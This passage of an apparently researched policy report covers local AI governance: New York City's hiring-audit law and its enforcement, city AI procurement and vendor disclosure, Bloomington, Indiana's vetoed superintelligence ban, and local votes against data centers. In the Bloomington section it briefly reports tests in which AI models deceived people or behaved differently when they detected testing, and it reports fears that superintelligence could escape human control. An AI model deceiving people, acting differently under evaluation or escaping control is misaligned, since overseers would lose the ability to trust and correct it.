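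Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Group B's ratio is above 0.8, but it would have been 0.77 if the tool had advanced 46 of the group's members instead of 52. For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the ratio from the share of each group that scored above the median.

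Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it may be breaking federal, state or city anti-discrimination laws.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the selection rates, the impact ratios, the source of the data and the number of applicants whose group is unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as disability laws. Applicants who don't qualify for an accommodation have no right to a human assessment, so someone who objects to the software may have to apply elsewhere.

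Penalties range from $375 to $1,500 per violation, according to Gibson Dunn (2023), and they can accumulate daily. Wright and colleagues calculated a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, but noted that the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting. The law gives job seekers no private right of action, and enforcement depends largely on complaints. DCWP asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which an applicant who never received the required notice is unlikely to know.

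### What employers published, and what they could leave out

Wright and colleagues gathered the earliest systematic evidence by having 155 student investigators look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. About five months after enforcement began, the students had checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have sent notices by email or posted their audits where the students did not find them. An employer could also have decided that its tool fell outside the law, a decision the public could not check. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others were required to.

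The difficulty comes from the "substantially" test, which depends on how an employer uses a tool as well as on what the tool does. Two companies can rent identical software and have different legal duties. A company that gives the software's score more weight than anything else needs an audit, but one that says its recruiters give more weight to experience does not, even if they rarely disagree with the score. An employer can therefore leave the law's scope by changing how it describes its hiring process, without any change to the software.

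Employers also have a financial reason to read the test narrowly. Federal regulators or applicants suing for discrimination could use a published audit as evidence, and those cases can cost far more than the city's fines. This risk may have kept employers with worse results from publishing them, which would help explain why the published results looked so good. In the 13 distinct audit reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

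Gerchick and colleagues later searched for every public audit and found 116, in 44 reports, by early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report estimated that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law. Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, and one below 0.8 is enough to include it in the 53%.

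The published ratios are also less certain than they look, because 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that another 50 applicants in the example above had not stated their group. If all 50 belonged to group B and the tool rejected them, the group's selection rate would be 52 out of 250, or 20.8%, and its impact ratio would fall from 0.87 to 0.69. If the tool had advanced all 50, the ratio would be 1.36. Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the worst case is improbable. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

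Another weakness is that an audit can combine data from several employers and several kinds of job. An employer using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit that contains none of its own data. Pooling can also hide opposite biases. For example, a tool that favors men for warehouse jobs and women for office jobs might show nearly equal rates overall. A Stanford study described by Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. When there is too little real data, auditors can use test data, for which the city sets no requirements. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used random numbers in place of applicants' scores, so the results could not show how the tool treats people.

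### The state's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it ineffective. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. All 32 had published something, so neither review could measure how many employers had ignored the law.

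DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. With so few complaints, it would have had difficulty finding such evidence. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

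The promised interviews and demonstrations could matter most, because an investigator who watches a recruiter at work can see how much weight the score really gets. Whether the agency can start such an inquiry without a complaint is disputed. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found proactive enforcement permissible but rare. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

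The agency has since become more aggressive. Mayor Mamdani's DCWP commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given the agency more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools in case the agency investigates. There is less sign that enforcement of Local Law 144 itself has changed. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025. In an August survey of recent developments in AI employment rules, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still cited the Comptroller's audit as the development for New York City.

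### New York's standards for its own AI

A city can order its own agencies to follow a procedure, which avoids disputes over whether a law covers them. New York's council did this in November 2025 when it passed the GUARD Act, a package of three bills. One creates an office to audit and monitor the AI tools that agencies use and to investigate public complaints. Another requires citywide standards for fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation. The third requires the office to publish a list of every AI system it has assessed before deployment. The council contrasted the package with the previous administration's AI plan, whose principles were optional for agencies.

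The office was due to open by June 2026. By the start of September, the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The same article described a follow-up report by the State Comptroller, who had found the city's approach to AI "incomplete and ad hoc" in 2023. The city had since defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, formed a steering committee and begun assessing risks. But it still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for public concerns, and it relied on agencies to report their own tools.

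Six people would have to oversee AI in agencies as different as the police and the child welfare service. They could still affect vendors if a poor assessment stopped a purchase, or if a vendor had to supply test results to avoid a poor assessment. In its response to the Comptroller, the city cited a record number of algorithmic tools in its latest annual disclosure. The increase could mean that agencies are reporting better, using more AI, or both.

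### What the GovAI Coalition asks vendors

Most local governments have fewer than six people to examine AI products. The GovAI Coalition, which began in San José, California, in 2023, lets them share the work. It has grown to more than 600 public-sector organizations, and over 50 vendors participate. Its best-known tool is the AI FactSheet, a set of 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry.

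In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies. They scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure). Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets receiving the top score. On training data, 22 received the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". More than half reported no performance results, and several of the rest gave figures from internal tests that a buyer could not check.

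Vendors had reasons to disclose little. Some treated the form as advertising, and others feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public records requests. The coalition has some bargaining power because vendors generally have to complete a FactSheet to join it or sell to its members. However, its reviewers mainly check that answers are complete, not that they are accurate or technically sound, so a vendor can satisfy the requirement with a vague answer.

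Kuehnert and colleagues think the form is more useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor writes that human reviewers deal with bias, the city has an obvious follow-up question. One agency employee described a vendor that answered more openly because it did not expect a trap. This seems right if the city has staff who know what to ask next. Otherwise, the city still has to trust the vendor, unless it pays for its own tests or makes specific results a condition of the contract.

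### Whether cities have bargaining power

Purchasing gives a city influence only if it can refuse to buy, which can be difficult. In June 2026 Georgeanne White, the city manager of Fresno, California, told the local news outlet Fresnoland that the city was "absolutely captive" to the companies whose software it needs. She said that suppliers stop servicing a product if the city does not keep it updated, and that the updates increasingly include AI.

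Fresno's contract with Axon, which makes police body cameras and their software, shows how this dependence can grow. The city pays nothing extra for the AI that drafts police reports from the recordings, but annual payments under the five-year, $18.3 million contract rise from $1.2 million in the first year to about three times that in the third and $5.8 million in the fifth. By then officers will have organized their evidence and report-writing around the system. A city in that position could still demand better testing, but it could not easily threaten to drop the vendor.

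In Fresno, by contrast, OpenAI set the terms. So many city employees were using ChatGPT that the company told the city to buy an enterprise subscription or stop using it, White said. The city blocked ChatGPT on its servers and told staff to use Microsoft's Copilot, which was already part of their office software. Having that substitute made it easy for Fresno to refuse OpenAI, but the refusal only changed which product its employees used and did not change ChatGPT.

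Purchasing rules, such as a list of questions for vendors, also fail when a city starts using a tool without going through the normal process. In Detroit, council members learned in January 2026 that an AI phone agent called Emily had been answering residents' calls in two districts for 12 weeks. One member said the council should have approved it before the trial, according to BridgeDetroit (2026), and another had not known it was operating in her own district.

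Cities would have more power if they bargained together, as teachers did with Anthropic through their union. The coalition's members could agree not to buy a product until its vendor met a common standard. So far the coalition has standardized the questions, but each government still judges the answers itself and makes its own buying decisions.

### Frontier developers

Local Law 144 places no duty on a frontier developer that only supplies the model. If a recruiter used ChatGPT to rank applicants and gave the ranking more weight than anything else, the recruiter's employer would need an audit, but OpenAI would not. DCWP states that the vendor that created a tool is not responsible for auditing it. Vendors may still commission audits to reassure customers, and those that have are mostly specialist hiring companies such as HireVue. Wright and colleagues say the law places the duty on employers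 partly because New York can regulate employers within its borders but not software developers based elsewhere. By contrast, xAI sued over Colorado's law on high-stakes automated decisions.

City purchasing rules also usually reach the vendor but not the developer of the underlying model. Many companies that sell AI to local governments build their products on models from OpenAI or another developer, and they told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not describe the training data because they had no access to it. Some suggested adding a standard option to the form for common models, since "everyone is using GPT". That would save vendors time, but the city would learn nothing new about the model. To get an answer, a city would have to ask the developer directly or refuse every product built on that developer's models.

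A city can make demands of a frontier developer when it is a direct customer. Fresno's technology department, for example, uses Anthropic's Claude. A contract for such a service could require particular tests or restrict the use of city data, but the developer could apply those terms only to city accounts.

Consumer protection law may offer New York a more direct route, because frontier developers sell chatbot subscriptions to its residents. WilmerHale says that DCWP, Levine's agency, takes a broad view of its jurisdiction, and the firm warns companies that serve New York consumers as well as those with operations in the city. DCWP can already sue over deceptive practices, and it has proposed a rule on AI chatbots. Levine spoke at the City Council's first citywide hearing on AI in October 2026, which representatives of major technology companies attended, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens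 workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. A bill introduced on November 12 would let the agency challenge practices that unfairly exploit consumers' lack of knowledge without first writing a rule against them. If it passes, the city could bring such a case against a chatbot's developer without finding a local employer or agency that uses the product.

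## Bloomington, Indiana's attempt to ban superintelligence

On November 4, 2026, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, home of Indiana University (IU), voted 7-0 to prohibit the distribution and deployment of artificial superintelligence within the city limits. Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of AI that would far outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. New York City's rules on hiring software and city purchases mostly apply to employers, agencies and vendors, while Bloomington's ordinance targeted a future product of frontier developers. Two weeks after the vote, Mayor Kerry Thomson refused to sign the ordinance, which counts as a veto in Indiana.

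The ordinance's sponsor, council member Dave Rollo, had been raising the subject since 2023. He fears that superintelligence could escape human control and cause human extinction, a danger usually called existential risk. A city can do very little about that danger within its own borders, so the ordinance's supporters hoped mainly to influence other governments.

### The resolution Rollo withdrew in 2023

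Rollo began with a resolution, which states a council's opinion and binds nobody. According to Bloomington Common Council's *Memo from Council Office on Resolution 23-13* (2023), the resolution called for officials at all levels of government to learn about the existential risks of AI, and for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI) until someone could guarantee that it matched human values and well-being. AGI is AI that can match people across all kinds of intellectual work. The resolution's only immediate effect would have been to have the city clerk send copies to state and federal politicians.

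IU still objected. About six hours before the meeting, the council's attorney relayed the university's concern about "potential impacts to technology-related research funding IU receives", according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*. The university did not specify the impacts, and the vice provost who attended the meeting did not speak. Jen Pearl, president of the Bloomington Economic Development Corporation, said the city should lead by working with IU's researchers instead of simply calling for a moratorium. Former mayor John Fernandez wrote to Rollo that he was "not sure this resolution sends a very good message".

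No council member disputed that concerns about AI were legitimate, but few were enthusiastic about the resolution. Jim Sims asked how anyone could align AI with human values when people had treated each other so cruelly. Rollo conceded that building a machine with everyone's welfare in mind would be very difficult. Steve Volan doubted that the resolution would move the state to act, especially with the state's flagship university against it. After an hour, Rollo saw that he probably lacked a majority and withdrew the resolution.

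Volan's doubt applies to any symbolic measure, since such a measure has an effect only if it persuades someone. Bloomington's resolution had already alienated a likely ally. The university's worry suggests that symbolic measures can also do harm. The resolution could not have stopped any research, but funders might have taken it as a sign of local hostility.

One resident, Peter Dorfman, proposed that the city resolve never to use algorithms trained on discriminatory data in hiring or financial decisions. The city could have carried out this proposal itself.

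### A unanimous vote in June 2026

On June 10, 2026, the council passed a very similar resolution 9-0. The synopsis of Resolution 2026-10, in Bloomington Common Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), matches the 2023 synopsis almost word for word. The council urged Congress to restrict AGI development unless someone could guarantee that it posed no extinction risk, and to work on international agreements to the same end. It also asked other local governments to help raise awareness and develop "shared democratic safeguards". Its only order was to the city clerk, who had to send copies of the resolution to the state legislature, the governor, Indiana's members of Congress and the president.

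Since 2023, Sims and Volan had left the council, and its new president, Isak Asare, had co-written a plan for how Stockton, California, should prepare for AI. Rollo had also contacted IU's Luddy School, where researchers work on AI safety, according to Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards* (2026). He could cite new evidence, including tests in which AI models deceived people or behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested.

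Some of Rollo's evidence came from a frontier developer. The preamble cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chance of catastrophe is 25%. It also cites a news report, published five days before the vote, that Anthropic had called for a global pause in developing the most powerful systems. A company thus influenced a city council, while Rollo was hoping for the reverse. When a leading developer warns of disaster, a local politician can raise the subject with less risk of sounding eccentric.

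The council did not check all of this evidence carefully. According to the preamble, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for a halt to AGI in response to an open letter from September 2025, but the article it cites is from March 2023. The preamble also states that AI training capabilities grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2019, with computing power doubling every 3.43 months. Seven years of doubling at that rate would be more than 20 million-fold growth. These mistakes do little harm in a resolution, but they would be more worrying in an ordinance that required the city to make technical judgments about AI models.

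The 9-0 vote also does not show how much the members would give up to reduce the risk. Bloomington Common Council's *Regular Session Memorandum* (2026) records that they split 5-4 at the same meeting over closing part of Kirkwood Avenue to cars for part of the year. The AI resolution required nothing of anyone in Bloomington, whereas the street closure would have inconvenienced drivers there.

### What the ordinance would prohibit

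Ordinance 2026-29 would have turned the council's appeal into a ban. Rollo consulted industry experts on the draft and designed it to temporarily fill a gap in state and federal law, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). The city could have sought civil penalties or referred violations to the county prosecutor.

The ban defines superintelligence as technology capable of both "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence and improving itself autonomously, Sandweiss (2026) reports in *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere*. Rollo described it slightly differently, as an autonomous system that can outperform people in virtually all cognitive fields and improve its underlying technology without continuous human supervision, according to Askins (2026) in *Bloomington mayor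 vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*. Under either version, a model that surpassed every mathematician but could not improve itself would be legal.

The ban is narrower than the moratorium the council had requested in June, because it applies to distribution and deployment rather than development. A university laboratory could presumably study how to build such a system, though running one for an experiment might count as deployment. Before the final vote, the council amended the ordinance, partly to narrow it and address concerns that it could affect ordinary users of AI.

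### A superintelligent model in a Bloomington browser

The ban includes access through browsers and apps, according to Smith (2026) in *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It*. If a California company released a model that fits the definition and ran it on servers in Virginia, the servers' location alone would not exempt the company when a student in Bloomington opened the model in a browser.

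The company is the most natural defendant, since it made the model available in the city. The student is much less likely to be one, given the purpose of the amendments. A harder case is a Bloomington startup that sells local customers an app built on the model. The startup is arguably distributing superintelligence, but it may know little about the model, like the vendors who could not answer the GovAI Coalition's questions about training data. The city would also find it much easier to pursue the startup than a company in California.

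A city official would presumably have to claim that the model qualifies, and a court would decide if the company disputed the claim. But researchers have not agreed on a test for whether a model vastly outperforms any human. The council's June resolution cites both forecasts that AGI may arrive within a few years and Elon Musk's view that AI is already beginning to surpass human intelligence.

The self-improvement condition is even harder to check because it depends on what happens inside the company. Developers already use AI to help build new AI, and the amount of human supervision can vary. Bloomington would need the company's records to tell how continuous that supervision was. A developer could also have a person approve each change and then argue that its model did not improve itself autonomously. Employers can avoid New York City's hiring law in a similar way.

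The city could enforce a ban against developers without surveilling residents, because an official could use a browser at city hall to check whether a company offers the model in Bloomington. To catch users or small businesses, the city would need to know which AI systems people use at home and at work. Even if it monitored internet traffic, encryption would usually hide which model had answered a question.

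The company could comply by blocking users in Bloomington. Online services can locate their users, but less reliably by city than by state, and the student could get around the block by leaving town. Blocking access also wouldn't reduce the danger that worries Rollo. If a superintelligent system in Virginia escaped human control, it would endanger Bloomington's residents as much as everyone else, even if they couldn't log in to it.

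### The mayor's objections

Thomson received the ordinance from the clerk on November 9 and had ten days to sign it or return it with a veto message. On November 19 she announced that she would not sign. Her statement, in WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026), raised concerns about research, legal authority and surveillance.

Thomson said AI was important to Bloomington's efforts to create skilled jobs and warned against "unnecessary barriers" that would discourage entrepreneurs and researchers. Rollo had tried to address this concern the night before. He told the council that the technology covered by the ban was "emphatically not what tech businesses are using here or at IU", and he praised the university for emphasizing human oversight and ethical use. If the definition matches his description, he is right about current products.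 But investors would have to rely on the ordinance's wording, not his assurances, and Askins notes that its technical boundaries are not yet settled. The university's reaction in 2023 suggests that even a measure with no legal force can make researchers nervous.

The mayor also asked what authority the city had to regulate violations. Rollo argues for acting partly because state and federal rules are lacking, but their absence does not itself give a city the power to regulate. Even if Indiana's home rule allows the ordinance, the state legislature could override it. In 2024, council member Sydney Zulich hesitated to support a council resolution against a pipeline because it might make Bloomington a target for the legislature, according to The B Square Bulletin's *2 change votes, Bloomington city council overrides mayoral veto of anti-pipeline resolution*. If legislators responded to the superintelligence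 ban by forbidding all local AI rules, Bloomington would also lose the power to pass more practical ones.

Thomson found the possible need to monitor private digital activity "especially troubling" after the city's recent work on protections against government surveillance. She was probably referring to the council's 7-0 vote, three weeks before it passed the superintelligence ban, to prohibit automated license plate readers and certain surveillance cameras (Askins, 2026, *Bloomington council votes 7–0 to ban license plate readers*). Her objection is strong if the city might investigate users, but the council could resolve most of it by applying the ban only to companies that offer a superintelligent system to the public.

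Thomson said the risks of superintelligence "deserve serious consideration" and thanked the council for its efforts to address them. In 2024 she had taken a harder line on symbolic measures and told the council she would not sign anything that "distracts from the mission at hand", according to the Indiana Daily Student (2024). She objected to the AI ordinance because it would be a real law that her staff would have to enforce.

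The council needs six of its nine votes to override a veto, and its first opportunity was its regular meeting on December 2. Seven members had voted for the ordinance, while Zulich and Kate Rosenbarger were absent, so supporters could lose one vote and still succeed. The council had overridden Thomson in 2024 on the pipeline and on a resolution calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. In July 2026, it failed to override her veto of the Kirkwood Avenue closure in a 4-4 vote after Rollo changed sides, according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington council falls short of overriding Thomson veto of seasonal Kirkwood closure*. The superintelligence ban resembles both kinds of measure, since it makes a political statement but would also give the city a law to enforce.

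After the veto, Rollo said he was optimistic about working with Thomson on a version she might sign, and she said she looked forward to continuing that work. The ban has no legal force unless the council overrides the veto or she accepts a new version.

### Whether the ordinance could spur other governments

WBIW reported that local leaders hoped Bloomington's action would encourage other cities and higher levels of government to adopt similar standards. This is somewhat plausible, because a ban attracts more attention than a resolution and gives other councils a text to copy. If enough councils copied it, Congress or a state legislature might prefer to write one rule for everyone.

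The ordinance did attract attention. Thomson credited it with helping to advance a national conversation, although she had reason to be gracious while rejecting the council's work. Some of the attention was mockery, as noted in the headline of Sandweiss's article. RedState, a national conservative website, published Smith's article under a headline daring the city to enforce the ban. Such coverage could make the subject familiar, but it could also persuade other councils to avoid it.

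The ordinance's text is not yet a good model for other cities, because a city that copied it would face the same questions about who decides what counts as superintelligence and how to detect violations. Rollo and Thomson could make it more useful by stating the companies' duties precisely and leaving users out. The evidence of Bloomington's influence would be clearer if another council adopted its definition or a state legislator cited the ordinance as a reason for a bill.

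On September 3, 2026, two months before the council's vote, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence. He was the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Because his announcement came before the vote, the ordinance cannot have prompted his bill. The council's June resolution came earlier, but it probably did not prompt the bill either, since the council sent it to Indiana's members of Congress, and Sanders and his co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar of Texas, represent other states. The council and the two legislators were more likely responding to the same public warnings about AI.

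The federal proposal is also much broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligence if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It does not have to be able to improve itself or vastly outperform people. A strict regulator might conclude that some models already on sale qualify, whereas Rollo insists that his ordinance does not cover any of them.

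The bill would ban development as well as deployment. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. That regulator could supply the expertise Bloomington lacks. The council can offer Congress little help in drafting such a law, but it could give Indiana's representatives some evidence that local politicians in their state want one.

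The ordinance gives frontier developers no immediate reason to change anything because, by Rollo's own account, no existing product is superintelligent. California and New York have instead placed duties on developers of the most advanced existing models. Bloomington has no comparable market, but it could use its purchasing power, as Dorfman suggested in 2023 for discriminatory algorithms. For example, it could refuse to buy AI from any developer that had not published a safety framework. That would not prevent superintelligence, but the city could check whether a developer had complied.

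## Local votes on data centers

Any city can tell when a company wants to build a data center, while Bloomington's officials would struggle to determine whether a model was superintelligent. Frontier developers train and run their models in data centers, which are large buildings full of computer chips that need land, a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling. A company can offer a chatbot in a town without local permission, but to build a data center there it needs local permits and a power connection, and residents can argue against them at a hearing.

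Cities also have a stronger legal basis for these votes than for most AI rules. Zoning is a long-established local power, and President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws largely exempted data center infrastructure from the federal law it proposed. But rejecting a data center blocks only the building. Residents can still use models that run elsewhere, and the developer can look for a town that wants the project.

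### How local governments restrict data centers

Zoning divides a city into districts and lists what people may build in each. If a district's list does not include data centers, a company that wants to build one there must ask for a rezoning or a special permit, which the council or zoning board can refuse. A city can also exclude large data centers from every district.

A moratorium freezes new applications while officials study the subject and write permanent rules. Projects already in the permitting process can often continue, so developers who expect a moratorium have a reason to file early.

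Size caps usually limit electricity demand, measured in megawatts (MW), because that determines how much a project strains the grid. Campaigners in Ohio proposed a statewide ban on data centers that need 25 MW or more, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. A cap at that level would allow many of the small facilities that serve hospitals and emergency call centers but block the huge campuses where frontier developers train models.

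Electric utilities and their regulators can also set conditions, such as making a data center pay for the new power lines it needs instead of spreading the cost over all customers. This has made obscure offices politically important. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) recounts that in Georgia, where data centers' effect on electric bills had become a campaign issue, Democrats won control of the state's utility commission for the first time since 1996.

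Ballot measures can ban construction or require voter approval for particular decisions. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, residents voted to require public approval of tax incentives, MultiState reports. An initiative in Janesville, also in Wisconsin, would require a referendum on any project above $450 million at a former General Motors plant. The city council had been considering an 800 MW, $8 billion data center campus there, according to Ballotpedia.

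A local vote does not always stop a data center planned for a frontier developer. Fortune (2026) reported that Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center and that construction began weeks later. The data center's developer had sued over the refusal, and the township settled. OpenAI and Oracle plan to use the site for Stargate, their joint data center program.

### The November 3 measures

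On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by a CNBC count that Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes. Data centers lost 40 of them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, lists the other states as California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, Ohio and Wisconsin. (Ruddock counts 13 states, so people evidently differ on what qualifies as a data center measure.)

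Across these contests, 77% of voters opposed data centers. These voters were not representative of the country, since more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which tend to come from places where opponents have already organized. But a June Heatmap Pro poll, cited by Fortune (2026), also found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centers near their homes.

Ohio's results may be the most durable. Ten cities and villages there voted on charter amendments to restrict very large data centers, and all ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote. A charter is a city's basic law, so a later council can't repeal the restriction by an ordinary vote, even if a developer offers better terms.

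Leading the Future, a political fund whose major donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, belongs to an industry network that spent millions on election races across the country. One of its affiliates concentrated on Ohio. Ruddock concludes that the network's spending achieved little.

### Seattle's moratorium

In April 2026, Seattle learned that four companies had approached its public utility, Seattle City Light, about building five large data centers. Together, the data centers could have drawn up to 369 MW, enough for about 300,000 homes, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. The whole city uses 1,100 MW on average.

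On June 9 the council voted unanimously to stop accepting applications for data centers above 20 megavolt-amperes, a threshold equivalent to at most 20 MW of usable power. The freeze lasts a year, and the council can extend it by six months. City departments are studying how data centers affect the grid, water, electricity rates, jobs and public health.

Two projects, a six-story building downtown and a nine-story one in the industrial district south of it, had entered the permitting process before the vote and could go ahead. Krieg (2026) reports in *Seattle's Historic Moratorium Didn't Stop This Data Center* that they would add nearly 100 MW at peak demand. If both were among the original five proposals, the moratorium held back about 270 MW. The downtown developer, Digital Realty, rents space to other companies, so it may be hard to say which AI developer, if any, loses capacity when a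 city refuses such a building.

By July the city was considering whether to renew the moratorium, adopt permanent rules or prohibit new AI data centers, according to KIRO 7's *'Ban data centers entirely'* (2026). The state may also act. Sundberg (2026) reports in *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* that in early December Governor Bob Ferguson backed tighter regulation of data centers, while environmental justice groups wanted a construction moratorium.

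### Minneapolis and the mayor's veto

Minneapolis also had a moratorium, which was due to expire on November 21. On November 12 the council voted 7-6 for permanent rules that would have confined new data centers to existing buildings in two downtown zoning districts. Members who wanted a complete ban added a requirement that the council approve each project, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026). Other members hoped that a few small data centers would bring in tax revenue from downtown's empty buildings.

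Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance. He said he would sign the strict rules that city staff had originally drafted, but that deciding case by case would lead to "arbitrary rule making" and "a de facto ban". *Minneapolis Data Center Moratorium Ends After Veto Override Fails* (McBride, 2026) reports that on November 20 the council fell short of the nine votes it needed to override him, and that the moratorium ended with no new rules in place. A developer who applies before the city adopts new rules might be able to proceed under the old ones, as two did in Seattle.

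The gap in Minneapolis's data center regulation may be short. CBS News' *After mayor rejects Minneapolis data center regulations ordinance* describes a new deal that keeps the downtown limit, adds a size cap and drops the vote on each project. The planning commission will hold a hearing on December 14, and the council is due to vote on December 17, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis will try again to pass data center regulations next month* (2026).

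Council member Aurin Chowdhury had argued that individual approval would let the council ask what a data center was for, such as "AI surveillance technology". Her idea came closer than anything else in either city to regulating AI through a building permit. It would have been hard to enforce because a data center's tenants can change their software after the council approves the building.

### What voters objected to

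Electricity bills were the most common complaint. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people he canvassed brought up utility bills and data centers "almost every time". Studies cited by Fortune project that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. Household bills also include the cost of power lines and other charges, but the projected increases support the voters' worry.

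Mahoney also describes anger about air pollution and water use, especially in Black communities, where companies are more likely to put data centers. Much of the current opposition began in Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from an xAI facility. An organizer told Ruddock that rural voters in Texas resented tax breaks for data centers when officials were closing their schools for lack of money. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds concerns about land use, local control and the economic impact of AI.

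Some people did object to AI itself. Seattle council member Debora Juarez said she would halt AI and data center development entirely if she could, according to the Seattle Times opinion article *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026). But in the council's official announcement, she said the moratorium "does not stop AI or data centers".

Bloomington's Dave Rollo worried that advanced AI systems could escape human control, but that concern does not appear in these accounts. Some voters may have shared it, since the accounts come mostly from organizers, officials and reporters. But none of the ballot questions were about dangerous models, and the restrictions do not depend on how a developer tests its models. A company could satisfy most of the stated complaints by paying for its power, using less water and choosing a better site.

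### Promises to pay for power

Three leading companies promised in early 2026 to cover electricity costs tied to their data centers. In January, Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centers and would not seek local property tax breaks. The same month, OpenAI promised to cover the energy costs of its Stargate sites so that they would not raise local electricity prices. In February, Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centers need and to cover the price increases they cause for consumers.

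The pledges came after a year of growing local opposition and addressed its main complaint, which suggests that the opposition influenced them. President Trump had also publicly pressed technology companies to pay for their own power, so local opposition was not the only pressure on the companies. The November votes came too late to have prompted any of the three pledges.

It will be easier to check whether the companies keep their word on some costs than on others. A utility knows what it spent on a new substation and can bill the data center for it. Working out how much one customer's demand raised the market price of electricity across a region is much harder, because weather, fuel prices and other new customers also affect the price. A pledge binds a company more firmly once a regulator writes it into the utility's rates or a city puts it in a contract.

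If the companies do pay, they would be changing their conduct well beyond the towns that complained. Data centers would become more expensive and perhaps more welcome, but the models inside them would not change.

### How much capacity towns have refused

Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 25 American data center projects in 2025, up from six in 2024, according to Heatmap Pro figures in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. Together, the 25 projects would have used at least 4,700 MW.

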